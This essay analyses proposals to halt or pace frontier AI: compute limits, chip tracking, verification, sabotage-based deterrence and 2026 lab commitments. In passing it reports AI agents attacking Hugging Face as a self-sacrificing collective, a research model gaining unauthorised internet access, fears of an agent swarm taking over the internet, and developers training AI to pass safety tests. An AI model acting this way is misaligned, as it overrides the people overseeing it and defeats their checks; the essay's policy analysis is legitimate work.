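An H100 performs about 5×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly half its theoretical maximum. Sixteen of them therefore manage 8×10^15. At that speed it takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and about four years to reach 10^24. (Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.) The same calculation for larger clusters, with the authors' opinion of how hard each would be to find, gives:

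| H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Hard |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Beginning to get hard |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easy |

The main reason to think the limits could work is that the clusters hardest to find are also the slowest. The plan is weakest against a secret project with around 1,000 chips, which could pass the limit in under a month and which inspectors might not find. The search would also take time. The deadline is 120 days, but the proposal's timetable has clusters close to the 16-chip limit being registered only in the second year.

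### Why chips are easier to track than ideas

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but a chip factory is hard to hide there too.

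Chips also use a lot of power. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of a site that size. Governments can also demand sales records from chip sellers and question the technicians who build data centres.

Inspectors need satellites only to find sites to visit, so it doesn't matter that, as Kaplan rightly says, a satellite can't show what a data centre is doing. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, since smelters use about as much power as data centres and a government could secretly convert one into a data centre.

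*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. An inspector who knows how many chips a factory shipped can ask where each one went. This works well for new chips but less well for the millions sold before tracking began.

### Checking what the chips are doing

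Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are training a model or running an existing one, which is called inference. One promising method uses the fact that chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send out text but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the building but would not need to see any code.

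Other methods include repeating some of a data centre's declared work to check that the declaration was honest, and fitting each chip with a secure processor that monitors it and resists tampering. They differ in how soon they could be ready:

| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Now, if governments let them in |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology |
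| One design of secure processor, added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, plus time to install |
| Controls built into chips that could resist a government afraid of being caught | Two to five years |
| Most other methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey | Years of research |

The estimate of two to five years dates from 2024, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards the monitoring technology. But their draft does not depend on it. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch it off until they can. An agreement would therefore still be possible without good monitoring technology, but it would be more expensive because more chips would sit idle.

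Inference is harder to police than training, because running an existing model is legal but using it to invent better AI is not. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this difficulty mattered little, since the models of the time did not seem able to speed up AI research much. It matters more now, because AI coding agents already have a "crucial role" in building AI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

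### Policing research

Research is hard to restrict because a better way to train AI might fit on a single page, which a researcher can memorize. The draft restricts it anyway, because limits on chips would otherwise become less effective as algorithms improve. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it about sevenfold.

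*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could enforce a ban on frontier AI research. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight is half the number the draft agreement lets anyone own without telling the authorities, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

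Small experiments are not always enough, though. AI developers report that many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands. A secret team would have to test its ideas on a larger cluster, which is easier to find, or proceed without knowing whether they work at scale. If it used a legal data centre for the final training run, inspectors reviewing the code could notice an unpublished method. This check would fail only if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

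Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, from auditors inside AI companies to sting operations and lie detectors. Whistleblowers and ordinary spying are probably the most useful for detecting secret projects. The draft agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% for a team of 200 but only 18% for a team of 20. The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be much lower in a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden despite its size. However, its scientists did not expect their work to kill their own families, and people who did expect that might be more willing to report it.

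Most researchers would probably obey the law without much surveillance. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Progress might slow less than that, because a hundred researchers do not make discoveries a hundred times as fast as one.

The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also small, plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, so intelligence agencies could track many of them. But this advantage disappears if AI learns to do the research itself. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any people who might reveal it. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a ban on research, but it would clearly be easier before AI can do the research itself.

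### Split sites, smuggled chips and open models

Someone could try to evade the limits by training one model across many small sites. The MIRI draft forbids this, because it counts chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but the sites could be hard to find. If the slow connections between sites did not reduce training speed, sixteen hidden sites with sixteen H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, using about $8 million worth of chips. A commenter on the online essay *treaties regulations and research can be complements* objects that the draft has no way to catch decentralised training.

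The draft addresses this by banning research into decentralised training and leaving a wide safety margin. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would break the rules but would probably not be dangerous, at least with 2025 algorithms. To reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, a violator would need about 400 such sites and $200 million worth of chips. A government could afford that, but it would have to obtain more than 6,000 chips without inspectors noticing they were missing, and keep hundreds of sites secret.

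Smuggling makes the chips easier to obtain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one data centre could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. A data centre that size would be easy to spot, but the chips would be much harder to find if they were spread across many small sites. Smuggled chips should become less of a problem if inspectors can control new production, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years.

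Nobody can recall the capable models that anyone can already download. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly. The draft allows people to keep using these models and bans only further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in less than five months. Someone with half a million dollars could therefore break this rule on chips that nobody has to declare, which is a good reason to lower the limit on further training or the limit on undeclared chips.

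The longer governments wait, the better the models in circulation will be. If an open model could already do dangerous research, inspectors would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Governments and companies would worry that foreign inspectors might steal model weights, trade secrets or military data. Under the draft, inspectors could not take storage devices out of a data centre, and sensitive sites would get more automated monitoring and fewer visits. Scher suggests having an AI read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Both sides would have to trust that the AI was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it saw all the code.

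Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to verify. They often have more than 16 chips' worth of computing power for reasons unrelated to AI, and no army wants its rival's inspectors inside. But a government planning to cheat would choose such a site. If inspectors' access is limited, each side must rely more on its own spies. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan.

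Imperfect verification can still be useful. The more dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be, the less confidence they need that a rival will comply, so frightened leaders might accept inspections that mildly worried leaders would not.

### What would happen to a violator

A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. With the United States and China as its only members, each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused no right to refuse, although no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. A veto would look very suspicious, but it would not reveal what was in the building.

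If a country were building superintelligence, the others would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. The draft requires them to explain publicly what they are attacking and why, and to stop once the threat is gone. It also forbids using the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

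The same measures apply to countries that never joined and to countries that leave. A country can withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This goes further than any withdrawal clause the authors could find in existing treaties. Obeying it would mean giving up the means to build superintelligence, so a country that wanted to build it would have little reason to obey.

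The bigger difficulty is responding in time. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in six hours and 10^26 in about three weeks. It might need much longer to reach superintelligence, but nobody knows how long. The other countries would have to notice, agree on what was happening and act before it got there.

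### How long it could last

The draft has no expiry date, and its authors expect it might have to last for decades. They think even five years would reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and would probably continue with one cautious, internationally monitored project.

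The agreement could fail much sooner if a country left or a secret project came close to success. The authors describe leaders who suspect such a project and have to decide whether to keep the agreement or abandon it and build superintelligence themselves.

Better algorithms could also make the agreement obsolete. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2.5×10^23 operations in a year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within their reach once algorithms had become 400 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, that takes ln(400)/ln(g) years:

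| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until 16 undeclared H100s could train the model in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 times (the recent rate) | 5 |
| 1.5 times | 15 |
| 1.2 times | 33 |
| 1.1 times | 63 |

A halt that controlled only chips might last a few years, while one that also greatly slowed research might last for decades. The technical body could gain time by lowering the chip limit, but the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. A breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, or a new kind of AI that needed few chips, could shorten all these times without warning.

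### Would a complete stop be easier?

Krueger thinks agreements like this leave too much in place. He argues that stopping AI is easier than regulating it, and by stopping it he means dismantling the AI chip industry under an international treaty.

As long as there are chips and factories, he says, some chips can go missing. If the United States lost a shipment by accident, China would have to believe that it was an accident, or the agreement might collapse. The two countries would also have to agree on which uses of the remaining chips are safe. That would be difficult because no set of tests can show that an AI will not turn against its operators, developers can train an AI to pass any particular test, and each country would favour tests that suit its own models. Even a rule allowing only existing models would leave a gap, because people can use those models to invent better tools.

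His best point is that a government that already has the chips can break an agreement and become a threat within months, or perhaps days if it only has to modify an existing model. If it first had to rebuild the chip industry, the others would have years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips because they think inspectors can track them and because existing AI is useful.

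But Krueger explicitly sets aside the politics of getting a treaty adopted, and a policy that is easy to enforce can be very hard to agree on. One reader of his essay pointed out that someone could reasonably accept his whole argument about enforcement and still prefer regulation for its other advantages. Another objection is that dismantling the supply chain would do so much damage that society might lose its ability to make technological progress. Governments might accept the MIRI draft but refuse to scrap an industry worth trillions of dollars.

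*treaties regulations and research can be complements* criticises Krueger for setting treaties against national regulation. It argues that fraud and discrimination by AI are matters for national law, while only a treaty can deal with a race between countries, and that national rules can create the audits and agencies a treaty would need. Krueger replied that he had not meant to oppose the two. He thinks countries can't slow AI much through regulation while they are racing, so a stop would probably have to come first.

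The commenter who raised the problem of decentralised training would start with a single government. California or another government could require companies to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and other governments could copy the rule. That would be easier to begin than an international agreement, but it would do little about a secret military project.

### Sabotage without a treaty

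In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country's AI project came close to giving it dominance over the world, or to escaping its control, rivals would sabotage the project to save themselves. Knowing this, no country would attempt such a project.

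The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would watch the project, then hackers or insiders would secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, the rival could openly attack its power or cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. The paper compares the covert methods to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It argues that building underground would not protect a country, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

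Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan", because militaries want the abilities it would prohibit and nobody could check compliance. They expect countries to break their promises unless threatened with force. The MIRI draft, published eight months later, provides for both inspections and force, so this criticism applies to it only if the inspections would fail.

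Deterrence by sabotage needs much of the same information as a treaty, since a country can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that such deterrence is stable only if countries can see a lot of each other's work. AI companies would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt, though both work at MIRI and favour a halt.

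*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But better security might eventually make quiet sabotage impossible. Each side could then stop the other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

A country would also have to decide when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. Under a treaty with a fixed limit, the two sides would still dispute facts, but they would know in advance which facts mattered.

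Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections, which would show that their data centres are harmless. So deterrence might lead to an agreement or support one, even if it could not replace one for long.

### Law backed by force

In April 2026 Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban could work only if it had the character of law. Force should come from a few known sources and follow rules that anyone can learn, so that people can avoid it by obeying. He wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

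He also thinks the ban must apply everywhere. If one company closed, other companies would hire its researchers and buy its chips. If only one country allowed superintelligence, a system built there could kill everyone elsewhere. He uses the same reasoning to reject violence by individuals, which would frighten the public and leave the rest of the industry running.

His example of enforcement is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he writes, the United States and China should say that it is terrifying them and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk.

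Yudkowsky wants governments to say all this bluntly in advance, because wars have started when a leader misread a warning. He cites the view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language about Poland to mean that Britain would not fight.

This plan would be plausible if North Korea were the violator, because North Korea can't make advanced AI chips and both great powers would oppose it. A strike would still have drawbacks, including the loss of inspectors' access, as happened in Iran after the attacks of 2025. But a clear enough threat of a strike might make one unnecessary.

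The plan is much less convincing when the violator is the United States or China. A missile fired at a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war, and the country attacked would be unlikely to keep its promise under the draft not to treat such an attack as a provocation. The use of force between the two would also be less predictable than Yudkowsky wants. Under the draft, a country may strike before the Executive Council rules on the strike, but either great power could block a ruling against itself.

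Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which officials from both countries could install switches in each other's large clusters that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Nobody has yet built a switch of this kind that a determined government could not disable, and the switches would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

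## Whether AI companies can slow down together

A treaty could take years to negotiate, but only a few companies are close to superintelligence, and their heads can talk to one another directly. In April 2026 Grace asked what stops them from pausing together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all warned that AI could be disastrous for humanity, yet all four keep building it. If they agreed to pause, Grace sees no reason why they couldn't persuade the other people they needed, or work out how to check on one another. One of the four has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, and another is famous for doing complicated things faster than anyone thought possible. China's leader would have to agree too, but she doesn't see why that should be hopeless either. The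 four don't seem to her to be "bringing their A game to this".

### Why four worried people might keep building

One answer from Grace's readers was that these men's power depends on other people. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis rely on boards, investors or a parent company that expect progress, and a chief executive who stopped might soon lose his job to someone who wouldn't. Musk owns more of his company but still needs capital from people who expect growth. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to hopes for AI. If every company paused at once, none would lose customers to a faster rival, but investors could still take their money out of AI.

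Another answer was that each company thinks it is the safest builder. Suppose Anthropic's leaders believed that a superintelligence built by xAI would almost certainly be misaligned. They might then accept even a 50% chance of failure with their own if xAI would otherwise build one first. This explains why a company would race a rival that won't stop, but not why it would refuse a pause that also stopped the rival.

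Ambition could explain such a refusal. One reader imagined two companies that can either split the world's resources equally or race. Racing gives each company a 49% chance of taking everything, with a 2% chance that the world is destroyed. If losing and destruction both count as zero, a company should race only if it values having everything more than about 2.04 times (1/0.49) as much as having half. Most people would value the second half of the world much less than the first, but the people who run AI companies may not.

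A third possibility is that some of them don't mean what they say. Investors who hear that a product could end the world may mainly conclude that it is powerful. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

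The last answer is that someone else would take their place. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) describes a "collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Even if that is true, the four companies could stop for a while before anyone overtook them. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months most of the time, so a three-month pause would probably not put anyone else ahead.

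The events of 2026 partly test these answers, because several companies said they wanted to slow down and some slowed down a little.

### A promise dropped and a petition signed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Dropping them cost the company nothing and freed it from a promise that might have become very expensive to keep.

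By June, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a company essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, who will hold back if the others do. But Anthropic took little risk in saying this, since nobody yet had a way to verify that the others had stopped.

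On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

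The statement gathered 1,134 of its 1,386 signatures on the first day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. A count that evening, reported in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), shows how support varied:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
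| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals are rough because they come from LinkedIn. xAI was conspicuously missing. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote on the same day that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was the greater danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed.

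Signing required almost no sacrifice from the companies, though it may have required more from some employees, since 267 of the first 1,134 signers kept their names private. The signatures showed people in the industry what others there believed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. An employee who privately wanted to slow down could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors wanted at least the means to do it.

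Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording much too mild. The opening sentence describes a better future that is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this with engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and who begin their joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the wording had to be vague to get so many signatures. He was probably right, but the vagueness also means that we can't tell from the signatures how much slowing each signer would accept.

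### Four chief executives agree

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

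He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
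2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. They could later confirm that a company had stopped when it said it had, though they don't slow anything down themselves. Anthropic said in June that it was waiting for this assurance. The main drawback for the company is that outsiders see its mistakes.

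The others answered quickly. Berkowitz (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Google's AI leadership also agreed within a day, according to Martin, and Hassabis had already proposed an American-led international body in July that could slow the whole industry if necessary. So five months after Grace asked her question, all four men she named had publicly supported slowing down.

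They did not then announce any common limit. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. He also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November.

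### How Washington replied

Step two of Amodei's plan depends on the American government, which mostly did not want to help. A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump called the push for a slowdown politically motivated. Some members of Congress were more supportive, including Gottheimer (2026), whose *STATEMENT* supported the employees' petition and called for mandatory rules.

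On 29 September Trump gathered the companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

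The accord sets no limit on how fast any company may develop AI and states no penalty for breaking it. Meta and Nvidia still signed, though their chiefs had both opposed the calls for a slowdown. Rivals will evidently sign the same agreement when a president asks them to and it requires little of them.

The government could have demanded much more. Earlier in the summer it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The US government can therefore compel AI companies within the country to hold back, but in September it did not want to. The earlier orders also covered only who could use finished models, not whether companies could train new ones.

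### What the pauses were worth

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, but it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

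OpenAI lost working time to these pauses at the height of the race, and it did not wait for its rivals to pause first. But it paused to deal with faults in its own systems, as a carmaker does when it stops a production line. A company can do that without accepting that it should also stop when its systems seem to be working.

Anthropic's actions in November are a better test because no accident prompted them, as Amodei said in a second essay, published on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to help make later ones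 more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 people, including senior ones, from capability work to safety and security.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead. Yet Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too small to matter, but the rise doesn't look like the punishment that a chief executive whose power depends on others would fear.

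The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its quantitative model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much time the delay would give everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that delaying pretraining by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This seems to be because Anthropic's scientists can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them when the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay to dangerous capabilities.

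By this estimate, only about 5–7% of the six-week delay to the training run becomes a delay to the danger. The 14-day wait is much more effective because it repeatedly stops each new model from speeding up the next. If developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, the median estimate is that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

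Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland is comparing it with the time until AI becomes dangerous. Together, their figures are a good argument for slowing down jointly, since a company that delays pretraining alone loses much of its lead and gives the world very little extra time.

### What Amodei wants from the law

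In the November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlined a law for companies at the frontier, with five elements:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and public reports of serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block both releases and internal training.
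- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier company.
- **A speed limit** on AI that improves AI, starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can work on its successors.
- **Pacing**, by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Lifland estimates that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He supports the wait but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. He would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than have regulators judge whether each model is safe enough.

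Amodei rejects a longer stop. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be made safe. The first reason bears on feasibility if those states would refuse to stop, while the other two are reasons not to want a pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. So one of the best-known people to say that a pause can't happen also thinks it shouldn't. This is roughly what the disbelief explanation predicts, although he has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%.

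### When a pause is a conspiracy

Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". The main difficulty is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

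Felstead, a lawyer who studies competition and AI, explains how the risk depends on the design. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When one model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The scheme could take several forms:

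| Form of pause | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells it when to pause | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High | A court might strike it down |
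| A statute orders all of them to stop | Almost none | Congress has to pass it |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also give antitrust prosecutors strong evidence that the companies made an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a poor defence. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

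Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering companies to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It could also create a narrow exemption. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise in published guidance to judge honest safety work under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors.

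The companies could still do a good deal on their own. Anthropic can legally delay its own model, and OpenAI can then independently decide to do the same. Nobody has taken an AI company to court over a safety pause, so it is unclear how much of the companies' caution about coordinating is legally necessary and how much is a convenient excuse.

### Critics of the companies' plan

David Sacks, a Trump technology adviser, argued that if the companies think they should slow down, they should do it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarises an interview in which he called safe products a basic obligation and complained that the companies seemed to be using safety to bargain for exemptions from antitrust law and liability. He was open to transparency rules and truly independent audits. But he opposed slowing the whole industry, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers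 to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic."

Sacks is right that a company can lawfully slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused. His argument works well against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice at all. But it is a poor answer to the problem of a lone pause achieving little, because the law may forbid a joint pause, which might achieve more.

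He would rely on product liability instead of official approval (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It gives them little reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, or to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed everything the company owned. Amodei wants liability as well as regulation and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

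Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the other direction, arguing that the public should not let an industry design its own regulation, however well its leaders mean. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. He also points out that every proposal would help Anthropic, which was already ahead and already did much of what it wanted the law to require.

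Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would not be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators invited by a company would work beside people earning several times their salary, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. If he is right, a rival would be foolish to trust the evaluators' word that Anthropic had paused. The law Amodei proposed in November would partly address this by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model, but their independence would still depend largely on who chose and paid them.

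On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the critics say Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cite its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

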